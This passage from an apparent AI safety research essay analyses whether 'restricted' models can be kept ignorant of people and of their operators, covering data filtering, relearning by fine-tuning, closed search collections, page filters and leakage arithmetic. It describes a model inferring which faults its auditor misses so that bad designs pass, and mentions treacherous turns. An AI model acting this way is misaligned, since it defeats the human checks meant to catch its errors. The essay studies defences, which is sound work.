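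Some of the filtered models' answers show what their training left out. One model attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three gave temperatures, as if the question were about cold weather. Rathi and Radford had not counted psychology as medicine, so the training data still included plenty about peer pressure, which the models could fall back on. A restricted model would lack knowledge of people instead, and might interpret pressure from a manager as a physical force. But these experiments don't show how ignorant of people it would be, because their training data still included text about people.

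The effect of filtering grew with the size of the model. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same trend in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed all viral proteins from the training data and increased the models' size from 8 million to 3 billion weights. At predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, the filtered models gained 36% as much from the increase as unfiltered models did, compared with 99% for other proteins. This is encouraging for restricted models, since a model that could design a transit system would be far larger than any of these.

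Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A capable enough model might learn a missing subject from the few samples that slip through the filter, or a few examples that a search tool returns. They think filtering would still help, because the model would have to reason about the unfamiliar subject at length in writing, which would give monitoring software more to examine. They had medical or weapons questions in mind, but the argument seems to apply to knowledge of people too. A model that has to work out an auditor's habits from past decisions will probably write down some of the steps, while a model that learned them in training may not need to. This assumes that the written reasoning reflects how the model reaches its answer.

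Filtered models can also recognise the subject that was removed from their training data. Rathi and Radford found that theirs could tell medical tokens from others almost as well as unfiltered models. After some training in refusing medical questions, the model with placeholders refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model with the same training, and it rarely refused other questions. Rathi and Radford think it only had to distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text. A restricted model might likewise be able to flag pages about people for its developer. However, the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a restricted model might not be able to distinguish, among the pages it flagged, testimony about a tired driver from a guide to its own auditors.

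Reaching this depth for knowledge of people would be harder. Even a small rise in the classifier's error rate made filtering much less effective, and most sentences about people look less distinctive than sentences about catheters. In smaller models, starting the filter 40% of the way through training also made it about ten times less effective, so a developer would have to decide at the outset what to exclude.

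### How much text undoes it

Undoing filtering takes surprisingly little text by one measure. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed the most medical fifth of a training collection. They then fine-tuned the resulting models on PubMed, a collection of medical research, until they could predict new PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model. They compared this with token filtering and with their own method, DETER, which removes the same documents and also trains against some of them. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step that makes it worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents. The amounts of PubMed text needed, in millions of tokens, were:

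| Weights in the model | Documents removed | Tokens removed | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, 0.10 million tokens is about 75,000 words, the length of a short book, and about 0.0005% of its training text. DETER raised the requirement twentyfold, to 2.09 million tokens, but that is still only 0.01% of the training text.

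These figures make filtering look weaker than it is, because predicting medical papers is different from knowing medicine. Glarou and Jaggi also measured how improbable the correct answers to medical questions were under models of up to 521 million weights. Before fine-tuning, the largest of these models with documents removed was 1.37 points worse than an unfiltered model. When it had caught up at predicting PubMed text, it was still 1.54 points worse on the answers. It had probably learned how medical papers are written without learning much of what they report. *Deep Ignorance*, which tested answers to questions, found that filtered models resisted 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on hazardous biology. The two studies' results may differ largely because they measured different things, although the models in *Deep Ignorance* were also about seven times larger.

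Computing costs are a minor obstacle even at 300 million tokens. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run would cost about $50, and they restored their own largest protein model's ability to predict viral proteins for $47 to $79. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that getting good data may be the main obstacle, because collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert work. This obstacle would largely disappear for psychological and social information, which fills textbooks, novels and newspapers. It might remain for operator information if the operator keeps its documents private.

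Larger models may also relearn faster relative to the amount of text they were trained on. In the document-removal results, the amount of medical text needed fell slightly as the models grew, while the training text grew ninefold, so the amount needed fell about twelvefold as a share of the training text. Rathi and Radford also saw this share fall, though Maiwald and colleagues found that it rose in protein models. In text models, then, greater size deepens the ignorance but also seems to reduce the amount of text needed to reverse it, relative to the training text.

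Researchers ran these tests with an attacker in mind who has the weights and wants the missing knowledge back. The developer of a restricted model would be more likely to undo the filtering by accident, by training on records of the model's runs. Forty pages of testimony at 500 words a page come to roughly 27,000 tokens, so four such documents exceed the 100,000 tokens that brought the largest filtered model level on PubMed text. An agent could read that much in a single project. The model would probably learn more slowly than those in the experiment, because the pages would be mixed with a lot of engineering work and nobody would have tuned the training for speed. Still, a developer who wants to keep the weight guarantee should strip retrieved pages from the records before training on them, and check the model's notes and reasoning about those pages.

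### Whether people could search anyway

A footnote in *Deep Ignorance* suggests worrying less about search because a person could use the same search tool directly to find harmful information, so the model is likely to add little. This is reasonable as a point about misuse. Suppose someone wants a dangerous laboratory method that is already on the web. The filter is meant to keep the method from that person, and a model that finds the page and repeats it gives them only what they could have found with a browser.

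With a restricted model, the AI itself is supposed to stay ignorant. An auditor's colleagues may know which faults the auditor misses, and this does no harm as long as none of them submits designs. But if the model reads about those faults and fits its designs to them, bad designs will pass the audit, whether or not a person could have read the same page. If the page is easy for people to find, that makes matters worse, because the model can find it easily too. The footnote's argument keeps some force only where a user wants the model's help in manipulating someone else, since that is again a case of misuse, where the user's own access to books on persuasion does matter.

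Kyle O'Brien, co-lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, had changed his mind about the argument by autumn 2026, even for misuse. He now thinks it relied too much on the chatbots of summer 2025, which gave little obvious help to attackers who already had search tools or relevant data. He knows how to program, yet he gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. Having the same information as a model doesn't let a person do as much with it. Likewise, a person could read every decision an auditor has published and look for patterns, but few would take the trouble, while an agent might do it in an afternoon.

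O'Brien also worries that the paper presented filtering in general too favorably. It reported the limits, but he thinks it should have focused on breaking the method instead of showing what it could do. Filtering stops a model from learning a subject in its original training, but an attacker can still fine-tune the model or put the material in its context. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models become more capable. He thinks a robust solution would have to prevent a model from learning the subject later or reasoning about it in context, and that this needs new science more than larger versions of known techniques.

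O'Brien is concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Whoever downloads one can switch off the logging, connect any search tool and fine-tune the model freely, which removes most of the advantages of supplying the knowledge as text. A developer that runs a restricted model only on its own servers keeps control of the logging, search tools and fine-tuning, but still faces the problem of context. If someone stole the weights, the rest of O'Brien's worries would also apply.

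## The view that the guarantee must cover everything the model can read

A developer who has removed information about people from the training data can hold everything the model reads afterwards to the same standard. On this view, curation fails only when someone connects the model to the uncurated web. This view is compatible with most of the pessimistic argument, including Shumailov and colleagues' conclusion that developers must filter what goes into a model. It also suits STEM AI, whose safety condition has to hold during every run.

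The pessimistic argument depended on $I(D;H \mid W,Q)$, the information about people, $H$, that the retrieved text $D$ adds, which the developer couldn't limit. But suppose the model can search only a fixed collection $C$. What it retrieves then depends only on its weights $W$, its task $Q$ and the collection, so the data processing inequality gives

$$I(W,Q,D;H) \le I(W,Q;H) + I(C;H \mid W,Q)$$

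The last term is how much the whole collection would add for a reader who read all of it. The developer can reduce this term before the model runs by removing documents. If $C$ is the live web, the inequality still holds, but the bound is too high to be useful.

A closed collection is therefore much like a training set, because both stay the same while the developer draws samples, estimates how often the filter goes wrong, and runs a better filter. The stricter filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of telltale terms such as "pathogen", which came to 8.42% of the main training collection. A developer could filter a document store the same way. For knowledge of people, however, the list would need words like "driver", "passenger" and "committee", and it would flag much of what a transit designer needs to read.

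### A closed collection of approved documents

The closest tests of these designs come from forecasting. Researchers often test forecasting agents on past events, so they have to hide everything published after a chosen date while letting the agent do research. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, built one such test, FABENCH. Agents answer its 287 questions as if the date were July 1, 2026. In one version, the agents could search only an archive of about 20 million news pages and 684 Wikipedia articles, all as they stood before that date.

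Eight models averaged 53.0 without retrieval and 55.7 with the archive, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. Adding screened pages from the live web raised the average to 56.4, so the archive alone provided about four fifths of the benefit. Its share was smaller on technology, health and culture, between a third and just over half. Wang and colleagues suggest that the decisive pages on these subjects often belonged to companies, regulators and industry bodies, which a news archive may lack. A transit designer would need many such pages, and someone would have to check and add them.

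The confinement held because a page saved in June can't contain reports of what happened in August. Checking a date is mechanical, but there is no similar test for whether a page contains anything about people. The developer of a restricted model would have to judge 20 million pages by their content, and would probably end up with a much smaller collection. FABENCH is therefore better evidence that a closed collection can be useful than that it can exclude information about people.

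The ranking of search results can also hint at later events, even if every page is old. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a web search for "October 7", limited to pages from before 2022. The results prominently feature articles about conflict in the Middle East, although the date became associated with the Israel-Hamas conflict only in 2023. FABENCH avoids this problem by ranking archive pages with a word-matching method that uses statistics from the archive alone. A restricted model would need something similar, because a web search engine's ranking partly reflects what people look for.

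The choice of documents can also reveal what a model's operator is interested in. Wang and colleagues chose their Wikipedia articles by listing the subjects named in the questions and their sources. A model browsing a collection built this way could learn its operator's interests even if every article were about engineering.

Some of the text a model reads does not come from the collection. Several of the models ran inside commercial coding programs that add their own text to the context, and in one program that text included the real date of the run. The date revealed no outcomes. In a restricted system, however, the added text could include an employee's name or an instruction that mentions a reviewer, so the developer would have to curate it as well.

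### A filter on retrieved pages

A filter lets the model search the live web but checks each page first. In FABENCH, a second language model judged whether a page's content was public before July 1, without seeing the forecasting question. In the web-only version, it withheld 16.0% of the 302,561 pages it checked. It withheld whole pages rather than cutting passages, because the remaining text might still hint at later events. The agent got the same error message whether a page was withheld or unavailable, so it couldn't use the errors to locate the forbidden material. The screening cost about $1,200.

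Wang and colleagues tested the filter's reliability by having it recheck 3,087 pages with more reasoning. Of these, 14 (0.5% of the total) had passed the first check but failed the second for disclosing later information. If about 16% of the pages disclosed later information, as in the main runs, the filter missed roughly 3% of the pages it should have stopped. The true figure could be higher, since the same model did both checks and may have repeated some mistakes.

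Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, tested a similar filter against labels made without knowledge of its decisions. The filter blocked all 41 full pages that it should have blocked, but also 14 of the 109 harmless ones. It missed 2 of the 26 search-result snippets that it should have blocked. One of the two missed snippets named the film at the top of the American box office, which was the answer to the question.

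They prefer a filter that blocks too much, because the web usually has other copies of harmless information and the agent only has to search longer to find one. This redundancy is also a problem for a restricted model. If the filter blocks one account of how an auditor works, the agent may come across five others, and the filter has to catch them all.

Their filter also had the advantage of access to the question and the correct answer. A filter for a restricted model would have to detect anything useful about people in general. It would probably need a fairly good model of humans to do that, so the whole system would still contain one. A human model seems much less dangerous in a component that only allows or blocks pages than in one that submits designs for approval, but the system would not have the complete independence from information about humans that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted.

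Boundaries that are easier to set up, such as a search engine's date filter, are much weaker. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's filter on 393 forecasting questions. For 71% of them, at least one page contained major information from after the cut-off date, and for 41% a page revealed the answer. Some pages had changed since publication, some showed links to newer stories beside an old article, and some displayed the wrong date. About 46% of pages contained later information for cut-offs in 2021 and 2022, compared with 27% for 2025, probably because the older pages had had more time to change.

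A list of approved websites has the same weakness, since an engineering site that had no material about people in March may have a staff blog by June. Approval applies only to the version somebody checked, so the developer would have to save a copy of that version.

Blocking known bad sites doesn't work well either. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that find a test's answers online while taking it. In one medical test, agents could find the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Earlier research had looked for such leaks only on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, but the answers were also on forums, educational sites and question banks.

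The live web is also harder to filter than a training set because the filter has to judge the results of the model's own queries, rather than whatever a web crawler collected. A model that searches for reasons why inspectors reject designs will bring back many borderline pages. A filter that catches 99% of pages about people in a random sample may do considerably worse on these.

### Limits on queries and replies

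A developer can also limit how many searches and page views the model may make. FABENCH allowed up to 100 per question, and with both sources available the models averaged between 4 and 33. Models that read more pages generally gained more from retrieval, so a tight limit would probably make retrieval less useful. But the loss might be small for some models. GPT-6 Astra gained 4.1 points while reading about four pages per question, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 4.2 while reading about nine.

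A limit on the number of queries does not restrict their content, and one well-chosen query may be enough to find a description of the operator's tests. The developer could instead allow only queries in a fixed form, such as a request for a named property of a named material. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers the strictest version of this idea for the text that passes between a language model and its users, in which the provider approves every possible input and output in advance. The model then becomes a large lookup table. This would be far safer, but the provider would lose most of the reason for having a language model.

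An intermediary would restrict the replies. When the restricted model requests the minimum safe distance between two trains, a separate system reads the regulator's report and returns a number, a unit and a reference. The restricted model doesn't receive the forty pages of testimony about the tired driver. FABENCH does part of this. For each approved web page, its filter selects up to 500 characters of sentences to show in the search results, and it hides from the agent anything it looks up to check a date. However, the agent can still open the full page.

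Numeric replies carry much less information than the text would. A whole number from 0 to 999 can carry about 10 bits, so a hundred replies carry at most 1,000 bits, while forty pages of text take about a million bits to store. But ten bits were enough to identify the fault that the auditor skipped in the earlier example, so the intermediary also has to return only the distance that the model asked for.

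The model mostly loses explanation. It might receive a distance of 400 metres without learning that the figure assumes dry rails, and so design a dangerous line. It could ask about wet rails, but only if it thought to. The developer could add a field for conditions and exceptions, but would then have to filter whatever the intermediary wrote there.

*Deep Ignorance* suggests in a footnote that a company running a filtered model could keep dual-use knowledge, which has both harmless and harmful applications, in separate databases and open them only to trusted users. This would help against misuse, but letting a restricted model read about its auditors is no safer when the user is honest.

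Granting access by task would make more sense. A developer might open a store of research on crowd behaviour to the copy of the model that plans emergency exits, where ignorance of people would be dangerous. The developer could test those plans in simulated evacuations and so rely less on a reviewer's opinion. The copy that designs the rest of the line would have no access to the store.

### What a 99% filter lets through

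Suppose an agent reads 500 pages a day, 2% of them discuss people, and a filter catches 99% of those. The agent requests 10 pages about people each day, so about one gets through every ten days. Over 30 days, the filter has to catch 300 such pages, and the chance that it misses at least one is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. Other catch rates give these results:

| Share of pages about people that the filter catches | Average number missed in 30 days | Chance of missing at least one |
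|---|---|---|
| 97% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 3 | 95% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 26% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 3% |

The calculation assumes that misses are independent. They probably aren't, because a filter that misses one accident inquiry is likely to miss others like it. If the average number of misses stayed the same, more months would then have none, but several related pages might get through in a single month.

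It is also hard to show that a filter is this good. To be 95% confident that it catches at least 99% of pages about people, a developer would have to test it on about 300 such pages without a miss. For 99.99%, it would take about 30,000. Chai and colleagues reported a perfect result on 41 pages, but a filter that misses as many as 7% could also get that result.

The filter would also block harmless pages. If it wrongly blocked them as often as the filter in *Agentic Time Machine* did, the agent would lose about 63 of its 490 harmless pages every day.

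Whether three pages a month matter depends on what they contain. For operator information, one page could be enough, just as the missed snippet was enough to answer the box office question. A few pages made a large difference in experiments by El Lahib and colleagues, which measured accuracy with the Brier score. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. A model scored 0.24 on a set of questions when it had only pages without later information, and 0.11 with an average of fewer than five pages that strongly hinted at the answer or gave it away. But that was an ordinary model looking up facts about events, and it already had all the concepts it needed.

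Psychological and social information probably matters more as it accumulates. Three pages about tired drivers won't teach a model much about how people make decisions, and it may never have all three in its context together. If the developer clears the context every evening and the agent keeps no notes, the relevant period is one day, and the chance that at least one page about people gets through in that time is about 10%. If the agent keeps notes for a month, or the developer trains it on records of its work, the pages accumulate.

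### Permitted pages that add up

A filter could judge every page correctly and still fail. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a person can get information that a filter would block by asking a language model for harmless pieces of it in separate conversations and combining them afterwards. A filter that sees one piece at a time has no reason to block any of them. Their argument is about what models tell users, so it applies to what a model reads only by analogy, with the restricted model combining the pieces.

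Suppose one page lists the transit designs that an auditor has approved, and another lists the defects that engineers later found in the lines built from them. Both are technical documents that don't discuss how the auditor works. A model that compares them can infer which faults the auditor tends to miss.

Two texts can each have zero mutual information with $H$ and still reveal it together. Suppose $H$ is a yes-or-no fact with equal odds. One page gives the result of a fair coin toss, and another records whether the toss matched $H$, counting heads as yes. Either page alone leaves the odds at 50-50, but the two together determine $H$. The filter would therefore have to check combinations of pages, and 500 pages form 124,750 pairs and more than 20 million groups of three.

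Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the person has to know how the pieces fit together, which is an important limit. Curating the training data could therefore help the filter, because a model that has never learned that inspectors overlook things might have no reason to compare the two lists. But technical knowledge can again supply a substitute, since an engineering model has learned that sensors miss some faults and could treat the auditor as another sensor.

 

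*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) concludes that developers should judge answers by what someone could infer from them, and that proper defences will always make a model less useful to honest users. A developer can at least test a closed collection for such inferences by having an ordinary model, which already understands people, try to predict the auditor's decisions with and without the collection. If its predictions are better with the collection, the documents reveal something about the auditor, even though each one passed the filter. If they are no better, that is weaker evidence that the documents reveal nothing, since a better model might still find a pattern. The developer can't run this test on everything the model might read on the live web.

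### When the boundary is open by mistake

All these designs assume that the model can reach only what the developer intended, but this can be false for months without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that a misconfiguration had connected models in some security tests to the internet, although the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor the company that built the tests knew about the connection until a review that month, and the earliest incident it found dated from April. In September, Anthropic reported another from January, which the first review had missed because it left out some of the records.

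These were security tests, not attempts to keep a model ignorant of people, and they don't show how often such mistakes happen. But a mistake like this could easily matter more than the filter's quality. In the example above, a 99% filter lets through about 10 pages about people in 100 days. If a misconfiguration bypassed the filter for those 100 days, the agent would read about 1,000. Improving the filter from 99% to 99.9% would block only about nine more pages.

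Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It recommends that testers confirm the isolation before every evaluation, have the model look for ways out under close supervision, and monitor network activity during the test. The developer of a restricted model could do the same, and could also regularly request a harmless page from outside the approved collection, which would arrive only if the boundary were open.

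## The view that knowledge of people gets in with or without retrieval

On this view, a developer could check every page a model reads and still fail to keep it from learning about people, because it also learns about them from its work. People set its tasks and usually judge its answers during training. Retrieval is then a secondary problem, since a model that learned nothing from its reading or its work would be of little use.

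### What a task gives away

*Thoughts on Human Models* concedes much of this. It uses the term "implicit human models" for the information about people that a task carries even when it seems to have nothing to do with them. For example, if a brief for a transit system asks for stations at most 800 metres apart and a quiet carriage on every train, a model could infer roughly how far passengers will walk and that noise bothers some of them. Even abstract puzzles contain information about their designers, especially if the designers adapted them from a human problem.

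In the information formula, this leak belongs to the term for the weights and the task, so filtering the retrieved text does not stop it. If the developer also trains the model on thousands of such briefs, some of the information ends up in the weights.

Kumar and Garrabrant also conceded that it isn't obvious how to put a system without human models to good use. Even if a restricted model became superb at proving theorems or manufacturing things atom by atom, someone would still have to turn that skill into a future people would want. That means writing precise objectives that don't refer to people, and such objectives tend to leave out things people care about. A model told to minimise the average passenger's travel time might skip a small district because serving it would slow everyone else down. A common remedy is to state the goal loosely and have the machine work out what people meant,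 but it is hard to see how a machine could do that without modelling them.

For some tasks, modelling people may be the best way to perform well. A developer might want to reproduce a human way of thinking, and this could bring in information about human preferences that is hard to separate from it.

### Shah's argument from bits

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, went further in a comment under the 2019 post. He argued that each bit of information about what people want halves the number of behaviours an AI system could have, so ten bits would reduce 1,024 candidate behaviours to one. Real systems have vastly more possible behaviours, and the most useful system is the one that can obtain and correctly interpret the most bits. But a system with a good idea of what people want understands them well enough to model them, which brings back all the dangers of human models. A system without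 those bits is safer in this respect, but its performance is limited. Shah compared Apple's voice assistant Siri, as it was then, with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*.

Kumar and Garrabrant listed some safety methods that don't rely on human models, including containment and impact measures, which penalise a system for large side effects. Shah replied that these methods seem to work without human models only because their supporters argue that they are safe, not that they are useful. "Prefer plans with little impact" does give a system some information about what people want, but not much. Shah suspected that an impact measure strict enough to prevent every catastrophe would produce a system that never does anything.

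Developers could choose to accept less useful systems. Shah thought this was probably feasible technically but not strategically, because it would take either very strong global coordination or a single developer so far ahead that it could accept the loss. This is a reason to doubt that anyone will build restricted models, but it doesn't show that such models would fail to protect people.

The argument is weaker where it moves from having information about what people want to being able to model them. The 800-metre figure carries information about passengers, but a model can treat it like the strength of steel, as a fixed constraint on the design. A human engineer has already turned what passengers want into a specification. How often this is possible depends on the task. Another commenter pointed out that transit is an unusually easy case, because reliability and travel time capture much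 of what makes a system good without describing people, while human values in general can't be written down so concisely. Shah's ceiling therefore looks low for a model that advises on family policy and fairly high for one that designs railways.

### Concepts that people made

One commenter thought that avoiding implicit human models was generally infeasible, because practically any set of concepts people use to describe the world is already human. The commenter named quantum field theory as a possible exception but wasn't sure of it. Methods for measuring side effects are a good example, since Kumar and Garrabrant hoped to make them independent of people. Such a method can't count every physical change as a side effect, so it has to group similar states of the world together. Researchers tend to choose the groups according to what people value, so that demolishing a house counts as a change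 but rearranging a pile of gravel probably doesn't.

The reply was that the aim is to avoid particular hazards, and independence from people is only a means to that. If a definition of "human-independent" implies that only fundamental physics is safe, the definition is wrong, and researchers should return to their reasons for wanting independence. This seems right, because a model can learn something about people from the concept of a house, but not which faults an auditor will miss, and the audit argument depends on information of the latter kind.

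The commenter who had raised quantum field theory later suggested that a system may need some human modelling to be competitive. If so, developers who push hard to reduce the total may get systems that do less of it, but mostly in implicit ways that are difficult to understand. This is almost an argument for retrieval, because when a model learns about passengers from a web page, a reviewer can read that page in the log. If the model picks up the same knowledge from the wording of a thousand briefs, no single document shows where it came from.

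### A scale instead of a switch

Kumar and Garrabrant had called human modelling "a configuration bit", a setting that is either on or off. In a public discussion with Garrabrant in February 2021, Shah proposed a scale from 0 to 10 instead. According to Bensinger's published transcript, *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (2021), Shah mainly argued that a system's position on the scale depends mostly on its task and much less on where its training feedback comes from. A very capable physics system trained with human feedback might still know little about people. Shah therefore favoured pushing AI towards work such as physics and engineering and away from work such as sales and marketing.

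Garrabrant thought feedback mattered more than this. In the training methods they were discussing, people judge both the answer and how the system reached it. Feedback on the answer can be fairly independent of people, since a simulated bridge stands or falls regardless of what anyone thinks. Feedback on reasoning also depends on what the judges find clear or suspicious, and a system can learn those preferences along with the physics.

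Shah accepted the point and said he had not appreciated it before the conversation. He guessed that feedback on reasoning would "10x" the amount of information about humans for a physics system, though he said he had made up the number, and would add something like 1% for sales or marketing. Suppose a physics task carries 1 unit of information about people and a marketing task carries 1,000. The feedback would raise the first to 10 and the second to 1,010, so the physics system would still have only about a hundredth as much information about people as the marketing system.

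Feedback could also leak operator information directly. Suppose the people who will audit a model's transit designs also grade its reasoning in training, and they never object to careless reasoning about ventilation. The model then learns that such carelessness goes unpenalized. Its weights now reflect the auditors' blind spot, although its training text never mentioned the auditors and it may have no representation of them.

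To reduce this leak, a developer could have different people do the grading and the final audit, or could score only results, using simulations where possible. Garrabrant acknowledged that a system scored only on results has to discover for itself how to reason, and may end up reasoning in an alien way that people find harder to follow. Shah was unenthusiastic about versions of these methods without feedback on reasoning, and Garrabrant guessed that the methods' keenest supporters would be too. A developer who wants an ignorant model has to weigh the leak against the risk of alien reasoning, whether or not the model can search.

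It may also be hard to get such a model to work at all. Shah came to believe, because of DeepMind's protein structure predictor AlphaFold, that superhuman scientific work without human models is possible in some cases. He would still have bet against training an AI to reason well about science in general without learning how from people, because learning from people is so much easier. Garrabrant mentioned methods like those behind strong Go programs, which learn by playing against themselves, and Kumar and Garrabrant had suggested training in software-generated virtual worlds. A system trained in such a world would probably know very little about people. It also couldn't read a web page without first learning a human language, so a search tool would be little use to it.

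Neither had persuaded the other by the end. Shah still wouldn't have put resources into avoiding human models, and he thought a plan that relies on human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work. Garrabrant wasn't confident that avoiding human models was safer, but he wanted researchers to investigate both approaches because they carry different kinds of risk and neither satisfied him.

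### How much retrieval adds to the leak

Shah's scale weakens the claim that retrieval is secondary. Even if a useful model can't be at 0, it matters whether it is at 2 or at 9, and a search tool might move it from 2 to 9.

The auditor in the earlier example checks for all but one of 1,024 possible faults. A model that knows nothing about the auditor has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing which fault is safe to leave in. If the wording of the brief suggests that the unchecked fault is one of the 256 electrical faults, the model gains two bits of information and its chance rises to 1 in 256, or about 0.4%. A page that names the unchecked fault supplies the other eight bits and raises the chance to 100%. A developer who noticed the two-bit leak, concluded that there was no point in keeping the model ignorant, and gave it web access would give up nearly all the remaining protection.

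The sources also differ in which people they cover. A transit brief contains more about passengers than about auditors, while the web may have plenty about both. Shah's scale has one dimension, but judging a search tool probably takes at least two: how much information the model has about people, and how much it has about the particular people who check its work.

The view therefore has more force against some proposals than others. It is a serious objection to STEM AI, which is supposed not to think about people at all. The 2023 proposal to exclude only operator information lets the model learn what people in general want, so Shah's bits are no problem for it. That proposal's weak point is feedback from the people who will later judge the model.

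Leaks and retrieval can also make each other worse. A model may infer from its briefs and grades that somebody judges its designs. It then has a reason to look for information about that person, and it already has some of the concepts it needs to understand what it finds.

Shah had a related worry about STEM systems far more capable than people. He mostly accepted that ignorance of people would help with a system only somewhat smarter than humans, because a successful "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it can get away with behaving badly, requires a model of the people it has to fool. But an extremely capable system with its own goals might seek more resources, which would give it an incentive to learn about the outside world, including the people in it, and it might learn very quickly. It would still need material to learn from, and a search tool provides far more than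 engineering briefs do. Shah's scenario therefore gives developers a reason to restrict what a very capable model can read, even if they can't keep it completely ignorant.

By 2021 Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had changed, but the new reason also makes retrieval matter. He thought that with perhaps twenty years of real effort, researchers might learn to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people. He had no hope that they would learn to tell whether a system is modeling people to manipulate them or for legitimate reasons. He therefore thought it would be easier to forbid all thinking about people than to permit only the harmless part.

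A detector for thoughts about people could still work if the task leaked a little knowledge of people, as long as ordinary engineering seldom set it off. Reading would set it off much more often. An agent that read ten pages about people a day would cause about ten false alarms, and if it tried to work out what its auditor overlooks, that would look like another false alarm.

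## How much about people and operators a model meets while searching

The figure of ten pages about people a day, or 2% of what the agent reads, was an assumption. The real number depends on the task, the sources the model can search, and whether it searches for information about people.

Suppose a restricted model has to estimate the fatigue life of a rail steel, which is how many times trains can load the rail before it cracks. It searches for measurements of how many loadings the steel survived at different stress levels, and opens five pages. The pages below are invented, but engineers use pages of each kind.

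| Page | What the model needs from it | What else it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Journal article | Stress and loading measurements | The authors' names, employers and email addresses |
| Report on an accident caused by a broken rail | How fast the crack grew | An inspector at the end of a night shift took the crack's signal for a surface mark, and a manager had postponed the next inspection |
| Engineers' forum | A warning that laboratory samples outlast real rails | A dispute in which one engineer questions another's motives and a third gives way to the most senior |
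| A railway's specification | The required life and the weight of the trains | Why passengers complain about noise, who approves new rail, and which tests it must pass |
| Manufacturer's product page | The steel's composition and hardness | Testimonials, and wording that plays on buyers' fear of closing a line |

Much of the extra material is harmless. An author's email address won't help a model get a bad design approved. The accident report would help more, because it explains why a trained inspector missed a crack. If the railway were also the model's operator, the specification would contain information about the operator. The product page doesn't discuss persuasion, but a model that read many pages like it might learn how people write to persuade, and a filter that looks for psychology would probably let them all through.

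The model can meet such material in three ways. Incidental exposure happens when it opens a page for some other reason, as it did with the accident report. Required exposure happens when it can't do the task without the material, as when a model designing a quieter rail needs information about which noises bother passengers. In deliberate search, the model looks for information about people, perhaps by following up the accident report with a query about why inspectors miss cracks.

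### Incidental exposure

Researchers have measured the contents of web text mainly to build better training sets, but search tools draw on much the same web. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text by topic and format. Personal blogs made up 22.9% of the text and comment sections, including forums, another 8.3%, while academic writing made up only 2.7%. Among topics, politics, religion, social life, and crime and law together accounted for about 21%, compared with 4.1% for science and technology and 1.7% for industry.

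A search about rail steel won't return a random sample of the web, but Wettig and colleagues found that a page's topic is only weakly related to its format. The relationship scores about 0.10 on a scale where 0 means the two are independent and 1 means each determines the other. Text about industry may therefore contain nearly as large a share of blogs and forum threads as text about other topics. A widely used filter that selects pages for their educational value raised the share of academic writing to 9.7% and cut pages about social life from 4.8% to 1.3%, but personal blogs still made up 16.2% of what it selected.

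*Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) found much the same in more than 90 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Homepages, news articles and blogs made up over 65% of the documents, while science, law and finance were among the rarest subjects. Common Crawl leaves out pages that require a login, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out, and so misses a lot of social media. A public search tool has a similar gap, but an agent using an employee's account could read the office chat.

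Counts of personal details vary widely. *Dolma* (2024), which describes a training collection, searched Common Crawl pages for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, and found between one and five of these on 0.02% of pages. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) looked for the same details in ten collections, including two of scientific papers, and found large amounts in most of them. Names are more common. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) used software to look for names in a sample of 12.8 million captioned images from the web. The software flagged 1.3 million possible names in the captions and 3.3 million in text inside the images, though such software makes mistakes.

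The share of pages about people could be 0.02% or more than 20%, depending on what one counts, and none of these measures quite fits a restricted model. A search for contact details would miss the story of the tired inspector, and the share of blogs includes welding blogs with no psychology in them. Still, 2% looks low for an agent on the open web. If 20% of its pages discussed people, a filter that catches 99% of them would let through about 30 a month, compared with three at 2%.

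A model may retrieve a page without using its contents. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested how four search agents use what they retrieve, counting a piece of supporting evidence as used if it appeared in the agent's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds. All four used less than a third of the supporting evidence they retrieved, even though they needed it. They would presumably use even less of what they came across by accident.

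Unhelpful pages can still affect an agent's work. In another experiment, six models answered an average of 26.1% of questions correctly without search. When they could search a collection from which the researchers had removed all the supporting documents, the average fell to 6.2%. Irrelevant pages apparently led them away from answers they could have given from memory. A developer could adapt the first of these tests by giving a model ordinary engineering tasks and recording how often material about people turns up in its later reasoning.

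### Exposure that the task requires

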